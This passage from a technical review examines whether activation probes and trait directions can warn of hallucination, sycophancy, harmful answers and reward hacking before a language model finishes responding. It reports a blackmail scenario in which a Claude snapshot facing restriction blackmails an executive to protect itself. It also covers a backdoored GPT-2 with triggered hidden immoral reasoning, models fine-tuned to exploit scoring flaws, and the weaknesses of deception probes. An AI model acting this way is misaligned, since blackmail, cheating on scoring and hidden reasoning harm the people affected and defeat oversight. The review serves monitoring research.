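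It would also miss confident errors. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this was one of the highest-scoring wrong answers. The highest-scoring right answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, so the score may partly reflect how famous the subject is.

### Estimating the risk of a wrong answer

Pre-generation detection means estimating the risk of hallucination from the prompt's activations, before the model generates any tokens. An operator could then have the model decline to answer, or give it documents to consult, before it produces an answer that may be wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's target is the probability that an answer sampled from the model will be wrong. This suits pre-generation detection because the prompt determines that probability, even though the particular answer depends on sampling.

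They trained their probes with a standard loss for predicting probabilities:

loss = −y log p̂ − (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)

Here p̂ is the predicted risk and y is the label, which is usually 0 or 1. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead set y to the share of wrong answers among their ten samples, which they call a soft target. Because the loss is linear in y, the soft target gives the same average loss as the true error rate, and that average is lowest when p̂ equals the true rate. They also prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same ten samples has lower variance.

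Their second change was to the probe. A simple linear probe averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens, which can dilute a signal that appears at only a few of them. An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has a trained vector q, and gives the token with activation h_j the weight

α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ exp(q · h_k), summed over all prompt tokens k

It then adds up the activations using these weights and converts the result to a probability:

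p̂ = σ(w · Σ α_j h_j + b)

Here w and b are also trained, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested these probes on five models of up to about 9 billion parameters. They compared the probes with prompt length and with a self-check, in which the model estimates whether it can answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
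|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Self-check | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe, 0-or-1 labels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe, soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Attention probe, soft targets, reading the answer | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The attention mechanism accounts for most of the improvement on the first two datasets. This comparison may overstate its benefit, because the linear probe used the model's last layer and the strongest signal was often in the middle layers. Soft targets added 0.02 to 0.03. On HotpotQA, two of the five models have results that are identical to two decimal places, on a scale of 100, with both kinds of label, which would be surprising for probes trained on different labels. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-way multiple-choice questions, soft targets lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.74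 to 0.57.

The last row shows how much the probe's score drops when it reads the prompt instead of the answer. The average drop was 0.04 on SQuAD, almost nothing on Natural Questions and 0.07 on HotpotQA. For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the probe scored higher on the prompt (0.82) than on the answer (0.77). The answer's activations can draw on everything in the prompt, so this result probably reflects how well each probe learned its task rather than how much information it had. Scores were lower for long answers. On RAGTruth, where models write extended replies from retrieved documents, the attention probe reached only 0.56 to 0.67 before the answer and 0.56 to 0.65 after it.

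These results reveal less about missing knowledge than they seem to. Each prompt in the three main datasets included a passage to answer from, so a wrong answer often meant the model had misread it. The probes may have learned to recognise difficult passages. Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not report results for a classifier trained on the prompt's text, a kind of baseline that outperformed the activations on trivia in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study.

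### Prompt embedding probes

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried to make hallucination easier to detect by changing the model's activations. They inserted a few trained vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning, as though they were extra words. They kept the model's weights fixed and applied a linear probe to one activation from each modified run. If activations have 4,096 entries, five inserted vectors and the probe together have 5 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 1 = 24,577 trained numbers, a tiny fraction of the number of weights in the model.

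The tests used three sizes of Qwen3 and covered trivia, school maths problems and medical exam questions. Activations were read either just before the answer or at the second-last token, once the model had processed the answer. The table gives the AUROCs for the readings taken after the answer.

| Dataset | Model size | Linear probe | PEP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.027 |
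| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.094 |
| TriviaQA | 32B | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.113 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.6B | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.059 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 8B | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.062 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 32B | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.079 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.6B | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.005 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 8B | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.034 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 32B | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.101 |

For the smallest model, predictions on medicine are close to chance even when they use activations from after the answer. The model may have been guessing, and its activations can't show whether a guess is right.

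Mrykhin and Malykh chart the before-answer AUROCs without printing the values, but they report that PEP before the answer beat the linear probe after the answer in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. This comparison changes both the method and the timing, so it doesn't show that early readings are as good as late ones. It does limit how much lower PEP's AUROC was before the answer than after it. In those eight cases, the difference must be smaller than PEP's lead over the linear probe after the answer, which is given in the table's last column. It was therefore less than 0.12 in all eight cases and less than 0.10 in most of them.

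The result is less informative about passive monitoring. The inserted vectors change the model's computation, so PEP needs a separate run and does not measure the activations that produce the model's answer. Researchers testing a persona-style projection would have to use unmodified activations, so the linear probe is the fairer comparison.

Mrykhin and Malykh also used each model's probe to check trivia answers generated by other models. The probe on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was typically the best detector, even when a smaller model had generated the answer. This suggests that an after-answer probe relies partly on information about the subject stored in the detecting model, and is not necessarily picking up a trace of fabrication by the answering model.

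The probes transferred poorly between kinds of question. When the researchers trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, PEP scored 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medicine and 0.52 on maths. The linear probe scored 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57. An operator would need to retrain either probe before relying on it for a new kind of question.

### How detectors hold up across tasks

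*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors under the same conditions, on 17 datasets and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Some detectors use only text, while others use token probabilities or internal activations. The table gives AUROCs for four of them, averaged over the models. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on activations labelled as true or false. MIND also learns from activations, but without hand-made labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were to the model. CCS looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite readings for a statement and its negation.

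| Task | SAPLMA | MIND | Perplexity | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Summarisation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Tool use | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

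The same detector can work well on one task or model and poorly on another. SAPLMA's scores range from 0.63 on summaries to 0.89 on tool use, and on retrieved documents, MIND scored 0.63 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.84 for Qwen3-14B. Detectors that use activations aren't always better. On Llama-3.2-3B, they averaged 0.659, slightly below those that use only token probabilities (0.665) or text (0.661). That average includes some weak methods, though, and SAPLMA beat perplexity on seven of the eight tasks.

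Even these results are probably optimistic for a deployed monitor. By default, the activation-based detectors average over the answer's tokens, so they don't give early warning. The benchmark also splits each dataset into training and test portions, so a trained detector has already seen examples of the task. None of the more than 500 results for individual combinations of detector, task and model is below 0.5, although many are within 0.01 of it. Some useless detectors should score below 0.5 by chance, so the benchmark may be reversing the scores of detectors that do worse than guessing.

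"Hallucination" here means any incorrect output, including a faulty program or a wrong tool call. A judge model sorts responses into correct answers, hallucinations and refusals, and OpenHalDet leaves out the refusals. Leaving them out would raise the knowledge reading's AUROC to 1 under both system prompts in the earlier example of a model that knows 70 answers out of 100. Without refusals, AUROC doesn't measure whether a detector can tell a hallucination from an admission of ignorance.

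### The untested persona direction

Experiments with trained probes have shown that a prompt's activations contain information about whether the model's answer will be wrong. Dong, Zhou and colleagues also found, in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, that these activations encode the confidence and factual consistency of the whole response. These results don't show that the persona-style hallucination direction captures that information. A probe trained on errors can use any difference between prompts that lead to right and wrong answers, whereas the persona-style direction is fixed in advance by the contrast between two instructions.

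No known study makes a direct comparison. Mrykhin and Malykh cite the persona-vector research but don't test a persona vector, and OpenHalDet's 16 detectors don't include one. Lambert writes that the projection at the last prompt token predicts how strongly traits, including hallucination, will appear, but the evidence for this is Anthropic's experiment with graded system prompts. CCS, the only one of the four detectors above that finds a direction without being fitted to errors, was the weakest on seven of the eight tasks. That is a discouraging sign, though the CCS direction is meant to capture truth, not a readiness to bluff.

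The persona-style direction might work before the answer begins. Researchers build it from activations averaged over whole answers, and He and Jiralerspong (2026) found in *Context-Answer Metamodels* that the last prompt token predicts much of the variation in those averages. But much of that variation presumably concerns the subject of the answer, and it is unknown how much concerns bluffing.

A suitable test would need little data, since the persona-style direction takes about 200 answers to build and the correctness direction works with 160 questions. It would need questions on which bluffing is clearly distinct from an ordinary mistake, such as those in SQuAD v2 that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) counts any specific answer to these as a hallucination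 and an admission that the answer isn't in the passage as correct. Its probes read the generated tokens, whereas this test would take a persona-style projection before the answer. If the test used only the unanswerable questions, the model would always lack the information, so the projection would have to predict whether it bluffs.

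## How early the signal appears

In one test message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user said they had just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended, and asked what the model thought. Claude's reply began "I'm concerned about this decision," whereas a sycophantic reply would have congratulated them. A reader can tell from those opening words that the reply won't be sycophantic, so a reading of the activations gives early warning only if it can predict this by the time Claude writes them.

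A model can be committed to an answer in two senses. In the first, p_t is close to 0 or 1, where p_t is the share of finished answers that show the trait when the model completes the answer many times from token t. In the second, a classifier can predict the outcome from the activations at that token. A model can be committed in the first sense but not the second. Aamir and Bin Adil's models always chose the most probable token, so the prompt determined whether they would give in, yet the capitulation direction predicted this only slightly better than chance.

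### The end of the message and the assistant marker

When the user's message ends, the model hasn't generated any of its answer, and its activations largely reflect what the user wrote. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that probes trained on activations from before the answer identified harmful intent with an AUROC above 0.9. This shows that the activations encode the kind of request, but a model that refused every harmful request could give the same result.

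The marker that opens the assistant's turn comes next. It is the same in every conversation, so it adds no information about this one. But it is the last position before the answer, and the activations there determine the probabilities for the first word.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compared readings at these two points in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers first had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main components of variation in activations on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated features. These vectors resemble trait directions, but come from stories about characters' emotions rather than from instructions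 to the model about how to behave.

The readings respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" reading at the marker was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the two messages differed by only one digit.

For the main comparison, the researchers used eight messages, including the one about cryptocurrency, and sampled the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply to each. Readings at the marker correlated at 0.87 with the average readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the full stop in the user's message. The marker accounts for about 76 per cent of the variance in the reply's readings, and the full stop for about 35 per cent.

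Both correlations were between two projections, not between a projection and a trait score. Neither people nor a judge model rated the emotion in the replies, so the 0.87 shows only that a projection measured before the reply predicts the same kind of projection a moment later.

The correlation also probably pools different emotions. The "loving" reading rose at the marker for all eight messages. If that vector is always high in Claude's replies and the "angry" vector is always low, the pooled correlation will be strong even if the readings don't predict which message will draw the more loving reply. Pooling over system prompts has the same problem. An operator would need the correlation for one emotion across many messages, and eight are too few to estimate it well.

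The difference between the two positions is still informative, because both correlations share these weaknesses. The full stop apparently comes just before the closing question, "What do you think?", but that question is the same in all eight messages. The stronger correlation at the marker therefore reflects further processing by the model, which has begun to represent its own reply as well as the user's situation. This favours taking the pre-response reading at the marker rather than at the end of the user's text.

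However, the forecast may not extend far into the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. They looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotions. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of test cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content.

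For emotions at least, this weakens the idea that early readings work because a character persists over hundreds of tokens. The model can attend to its earlier tokens, so its tone may persist even if the reading doesn't stay high.

### Anger, desperation and warmth

Emotion vectors, such as those for anger and desperation, could serve as alarms for hostility, but the "angry" vector can also be highly active when a model behaves well. In one case, a user asked for features to increase gambling-like spending by young people on low incomes. The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning, in which the model listed the harms of the request, and the model then refused. An alarm on that vector would have flagged a refusal that most operators would want.

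The study's closest equivalent to unprompted hostility is a blackmail scenario. The model acts as an email assistant and is given company emails showing that an executive is about to restrict it and is having an affair. No instruction tells it to blackmail him. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times on an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings at the marker.

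This is better evidence of prediction than the 0.87, because the outcome is the model's behaviour. But all 50 runs of a version share one reading at the marker, so the comparison has only six data points, one blackmail rate for each version.

Steering supports a causal connection. In one scenario the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time, and moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent. Weak steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Validating a monitor only on blackmail would count these strongly steered runs as prediction failures, even though the model was at least as hostile in them.

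The relevant vector for sycophancy was "loving", which had high readings where the model indulged an implausible claim, such as a user's belief that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. The researchers illustrate the link between the "loving" reading and sycophancy with selected transcripts but give no correlation. The reading rose at the marker on all eight test messages, including those that drew a blunt warning, which suggests that the vector also reflects ordinary kindness.

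In the grandfather example, the "loving" reading was high over the first answer tokens, where the model validated the user's experience, and fell when the model gently offered another explanation. A reading of the opening alone would have overstated how sycophantic the whole answer was. Some models soften every disagreement this way, so even an accurate reading of their openings would predict their conclusions poorly.

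Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests tracking desperation or panic as an early warning of misaligned behaviour. Because desperation can arise in many situations, such a monitor might catch problems nobody had thought to list. The blackmail result makes this worth testing, but six prompts are too few to establish how often the monitor's warnings would be wrong.

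### Where sycophantic reasoning commits

Many recent models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning between the marker and the answer, and they can shift toward a different answer at any token.

*Sycophantic Anchors* finds the point where a model commits to an answer, in the first, behavioural sense of commitment. It uses school science questions that each model usually gets right when asked neutrally. The user chats for several turns, often revealing a personal stake, and then asks the question while suggesting a wrong answer. In one conversation, which led to a question about tectonic plates, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami. The model first leaned towards the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. It then wrote a sentence citing the destroyed village as a reason to favour the user's suggestion, after which the wrong answer was more likely.

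To find such sentences, the study cuts the reasoning at every sentence boundary and has the model finish it 20 times. The importance of sentence k is

importance = (share correct without sentence k) − (share correct with it)

In both cases the model continues freely from the cut. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. For example, if 16 of 20 continuations are correct before the sentence and 5 of 20 after it, its importance is 0.55.

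Trained probes were then tested on detecting the commitment from the activations at the end of the prompt and at the anchor. The table gives their balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50 per cent. The last two columns use a lower anchor threshold of 0.2 and compare a probe at the sentence with a classifier that uses only the sentence's words.

| Model | End of prompt | At the anchor | Probe (lower threshold) | Text classifier (lower threshold) |
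|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7 | 78.4 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 72.3 |

The paper concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning in all four models and that the prompt doesn't determine it. This fits the Llama model, but in the other three, more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing was already present at the end of the prompt. For the smallest model, that advantage was 18.3 points at the end of the prompt and eventually reached 26.8. A fairer conclusion is that the prompt creates a tendency toward sycophancy and the reasoning strengthens it.

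The text comparison is also mixed. The probe beat the text baseline by 15 points in the Llama model, tied with it in the larger Qwen model, and lost to it by nearly 9 points in Falcon. The paper suggests that Falcon, which combines a standard transformer design with one called Mamba, stores the relevant information in places the probes didn't examine. But its Falcon results are hard to reconcile, because it reports 79.3 per cent accuracy at layer 34 in one comparison and exactly chance accuracy at the same layer in another.

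Anchors were most common 5 to 15 per cent of the way into the reasoning, which would leave plenty of time to intervene. However, the researchers tested the probes at positions they had already identified by running thousands of continuations. A live monitor wouldn't have those continuations to locate the anchor, so it would have to check every sentence.

"Commitment" may also be too strong a word. The study found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the Llama model, but only about 140 responses contained any strong anchor, an average of about ten each. Every anchor lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 points, so that share must have recovered between anchors. If the count is right, the model was swinging back and forth, and an alarm at the first anchor would often have come before its answer was settled.

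### Decisions made before the reasoning

Some decisions can be predicted much earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model's activations to predict whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Steering along the decision direction reversed the choice in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the choice changed, the reasoning often justified the new choice instead of arguing against it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a result closer to sycophancy. Mirtaheri and Belkin detected when a model's reasoning was bent towards a hinted answer, and their predictions from activations before the reasoning began matched or beat monitors that read all of it.

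Other decisions seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than a text-only baseline at 0.631. The probe's AUROC rose sharply only at the end of the reasoning. When the model had to decide without reasoning, a probe at the same position in the prompt reached 0.997. This suggests that reasoning can delay a decision the model would otherwise make immediately, so a probe that predicts behavior before the response when the model answers directly may fail when the operator turns reasoning on.

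The difficulty of the task probably also affects how early the signal appears. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupts a model's reasoning and asks for an answer. Accuracy was 1.5 per cent with only the question, 27 per cent after three steps and 56 per cent after the full chain. On problems like these, the model can't commit to the right answer at the start because it hasn't worked it out yet. Flattery doesn't require this kind of reasoning, so a model could settle on it much sooner.

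### Predicting harmful answers from partial reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) measured how much of a model's reasoning a monitor needs to predict whether the answer will be safe. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models that had become less safe during further training. They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, had the model answer from there, and used the benchmarks' own judges to label the answers safe or unsafe. They then compressed the activation at each sentence's last token to 50 numbers and trained a linear probe on them.

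They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 500-token reasoning from the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the probe had an F1 of 69 out of 100 on one benchmark for identifying safe answers, which were in the minority. GPT-4.1-nano, given the text of the reasoning, scored 52, and a text classifier trained on the task scored 44. People also did worse than the probe in a smaller comparison, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't.

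The probe's advantage over text was less clear on two other models. It again had the best F1, but a harmfulness classifier applied to each paragraph of the text had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on one cutoff (53.2 to 52.7 on one model and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other). Some of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a better-placed cutoff.

The probe's F1 rose by about 3 points with each additional tenth of the reasoning, from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning before it is reliable.

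They also varied how far ahead the probe had to predict. Given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, probes kept an F1 of 50 to 60 when predicting the answer 50 sentences later. With 0 to 5 sentences, F1 fell to between 35 and 40 for distant predictions. If 27 per cent of answers are safe, as in the shorter test on this model, calling every answer safe would score higher, with a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 43. The probe's distant predictions from so little reasoning may therefore have had no practical value.

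Those figures come from probes trained separately for each combination of the number of sentences seen and the number of sentences ahead. Probes trained only to predict the answer that would follow immediately did better on distant predictions. Chan and colleagues think this is because the outcome is often settled early. It may also mean that the specialised probes had too little suitable data, because a probe trained for the exact task should do at least as well as one trained for a different task if it has enough examples.

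The users in this study explicitly asked for harmful content, so a safe answer is a refusal and an unsafe one is compliance. The experiment doesn't show when a model becomes hostile to someone who asked for ordinary help.

In a newer and larger test, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models and updated their predictions at every token. Harmful answers became gradually easier to predict as the reasoning went on, which confirms the earlier result. Errors in mathematics were almost as predictable after 5 per cent of the reasoning as after all of it, which resembles the finding that activations before the answer already contain information about hallucination. How early the signal appears therefore depends on the behaviour, so a result for one trait doesn't transfer to another.

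How early the signal appears also depends on the model. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models to exploit flaws in how their work is scored. During the reasoning, the signal started high and faded in Llama and rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late when only 5 or 10 per cent of the training data was bad, and was more even throughout when the share was higher. But the signal comes from a classifier trained to tell a corrupted model's activations from a normal model's. It shows when the two models differ most, and the corrupted model's choice to cheat may come at a different point.

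### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some experimental models reason without words. They feed an activation vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token, so a monitor has no text to read. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, to reason this way and planted two triggers. The first trigger alone makes the hidden reasoning immoral but leaves the answer moral. The answer can be immoral only when both triggers are present.

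The triggers mostly worked. Answers were moral 94 per cent of the time with neither trigger, 92 per cent with only the first and 12 per cent with both. Ramjee trained a probe at each of six positions in the reasoning to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, which lead to different answers. He then tested whether each probe could distinguish prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with neither, which lead to similar answers.

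| Reasoning position | Accuracy when answers differ (%) | Accuracy when answers are alike (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 |

Ramjee concludes that misaligned planning occurs mostly in the early positions and that monitors should focus there. In his account, the model first plans something immoral and then suppresses it.

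A simpler explanation may be that the probe detects traces of the first trigger, since only one group of prompts contains it in both comparisons. Those traces would be strongest just after the prompt and fade from there. Ramjee paired the conditions so that the probe couldn't rely on the second trigger, but it could still rely on the first.

Even on his account, the early signal would predict behaviour poorly. When only the first trigger is present, the early reading is high but the answer is moral 92 per cent of the time, so nearly every alarm in these cases would be false if the goal were to catch immoral answers. Readings at later positions are worse at separating these harmless cases from normal ones, but they still separate the truly immoral answers with 89 per cent accuracy. The late readings may therefore be better for predicting the model's output, though an operator looking for hidden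 immoral reasoning would prefer the early ones.

### Warning time and accuracy

The trade-off between warning time and accuracy arises because a model samples its answer one token at a time. Let p_t be the probability, given the tokens up to t, that the finished answer will show the behavior. Before the next token is drawn, p_t equals the average of the values it could take afterward, weighted by the probability of each possible token. Each draw can move p_t up or down, and by the end of the answer it is 0 or 1. A perfect reading of the activations at token t could reveal p_t, but not the random draws still to come.

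Suppose a model flatters in 30 per cent of its answers to some prompt. It opens warmly 40 per cent of the time and neutrally 60 per cent of the time. After a warm opening, 60 per cent of answers turn out to be flattering, compared with 10 per cent after a neutral one. The average is unchanged:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

Before the opening, no reading of the activations can distinguish the answers to this prompt that will flatter from those that won't, so the AUROC is 0.5. After the opening, 80 per cent of the answers that will flatter have begun warmly, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Even a perfect reading can then identify only the kind of opening, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC can reach 1 only when the answer is complete, and the user may have read it by then.

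This limit applies to the best possible monitor, which can use everything up to token t. A monitor that looks at only one token can get worse over time, as Ramjee's probes did, because a later activation needn't preserve everything in an earlier one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoided this by pooling. For each feature in the probe, they kept the highest value reached so far:

z_t = max(z_1, z_2, …, z_t)

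This method averaged an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for probes that read only the latest token. The single-token predictions were unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. This instability doesn't invalidate the standard pre-response reading, which always uses the same marker. Single-token probes did much better when trained on each model's own outputs, averaging 0.86.

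Checking at every token creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly fired 1 per cent of the time and the checks were independent, 100 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of harmless answers. Neighbouring readings are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but an operator still has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate over the whole answer rather than at a single token.

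The value of an early warning depends on what the model does with its tokens. If a chatbot displays each word as it writes, the user has already seen half of a hostile message by the time a warning comes halfway through. An operator can wait until the last reasoning token and lose only computing time if a reasoning model keeps its reasoning hidden until it answers. This makes late readings much more practical for reasoning models, unless the model can take actions such as sending emails while it reasons.

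### When a later reading restates the text

If a reading becomes more accurate as the answer unfolds, it may only be detecting what the model has already written. Once an answer contains "I think it's great that you've found a routine", a high "loving" reading adds little to what the operator can learn from the sentence itself. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, probe accuracy rose five to eight times faster over the last five tokens before the end of the anchor than over the first five of the 30 tokens examined. The model may have been committing to a sycophantic answer at that point, or the probe may have been detecting the end of a sycophantic sentence.

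An unmodified model's activations depend entirely on the text so far, so they can't contain information that the text lacks. But the model has already processed the text, so a small classifier may find information in the activations that an outside reader of the text would miss. To test this, researchers can give a good text classifier the same tokens and measure how much the activation classifier improves on its predictions.

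A steering experiment can't settle this question, because steering adds something to the activations that the text didn't produce. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude on coding tasks it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time with strong steering towards it, and some transcripts showed no sign of emotion. Anthropic presents this as an example of an emotion vector affecting behaviour without leaving a trace in the text, but an unsteered model's desperation might not be equally invisible.

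A reading can also predict the next few words without predicting the outcome. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines a reasoning model on multiple-choice questions, just before it first mentions an option it will not finally choose. A probe identified the option about to appear 79 per cent of the time and the final answer only 30 per cent of the time. One of the experiment's controls failed, partly because models tend to discuss the options in order, and the paper excludes the result from its main claim. Trait readings could still have the same problem. A model about to write "You might be right" could produce a high sycophancy reading even if it goes on to disagree.

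A monitor is most useful when the text is misleading. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that in 3 to 12 per cent of their samples, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of harmless answers, their probes caught roughly 40 per cent of these cases. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed them, but the probes also had access to the user's request, which may have been enough to identify some of them.

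## Why directions built from instructed traits may miss uninstructed ones

Trait directions usually come from answers to prompts that instruct the model to show or avoid a trait, but an operator wants to use them on uninstructed answers. This works only if unprompted flattery, for example, changes the activations in much the same way as flattery on request. Much of the evidence on this comes from deception research, which builds its detectors from the same kind of opposing prompts.

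### Detecting the instruction instead of the trait

Researchers discard the answers in which the model ignored its instruction, so every answer on the positive side of the subtraction both follows an instruction to show the trait and shows it. The direction can therefore combine the effects of the instruction and the trait. Suppose an instruction to flatter shifts the activations by 3 units along one axis, and flattery itself shifts them by 1 unit along a perpendicular axis. The subtraction then gives the direction (3, 1), which has length √10. An answer that flatters without an instruction has a projection of 1/√10, or 0.32, onto this direction. An answer that ignores the instruction and stays honest has a projection of 9/√10, or 2.85. A monitor with a threshold between these values would flag the honest answer and miss the flattering one.

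*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) suggests that a probe trained on instructed deception can detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. System prompts told Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and Kumar trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer's last token. The models often failed to lie, so 29 to 41 per cent of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct. If the probe detected lying, it should have been unable to distinguish those answers from honest ones, and its AUROC should have been near 0.5. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.999 for those answers and 0.998 for real lies. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 0.998 for those answers and 1.000 for real lies.

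Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting either the type of prompt or an intention to deceive, whether or not the deception succeeds. This test can't distinguish between the two, and the probe would help an operator find unprompted lies only if it detects the intention.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a similar probe on lies that models told for different reasons. They had Gemma-2-9B process true statements after a system prompt that told it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained the probe to distinguish the two prompts. The statements were the same under both prompts, so the probe could rely only on the prompt's effect. On a dataset where the model is explicitly told to lie, the probe had an AUROC of 0.984. On a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they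 believe, the AUROC was 0.374, meaning that lies tended to score lower than honest answers.

The wording of the prompts affected performance more than anything else the researchers varied, explaining 70.6 per cent of the variance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the set of facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figure for wording was 71.0 per cent. A pair of prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK questions to 0.697, but this score is probably somewhat inflated because the pair was the best of 23 tested on the same questions. Probes trained on the test datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive answers even where a probe built from general instructions fails. A sycophancy direction built from prompts about pleasing the user could similarly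 miss a model that gives in under pressure.

However, a direction doesn't have to come from an instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They described a character called Alex, for example as someone whose every action is meant to cause harm, and had the model continue a sentence beginning "If Alex". These directions, which were used in the steering tests described earlier, therefore can't represent only obedience. But a description of Alex still specifies the trait in advance, and successful steering is not evidence that a direction can predict the trait.

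Researchers could remove the instruction's effect by using the same system prompt for every answer and subtracting the average activation for honest answers from the average for flattering ones. The directions from emergent misalignment already avoid this effect. For sycophancy, researchers would need prompts that lead the model to flatter only some of the time.

### Topics that obscure the trait

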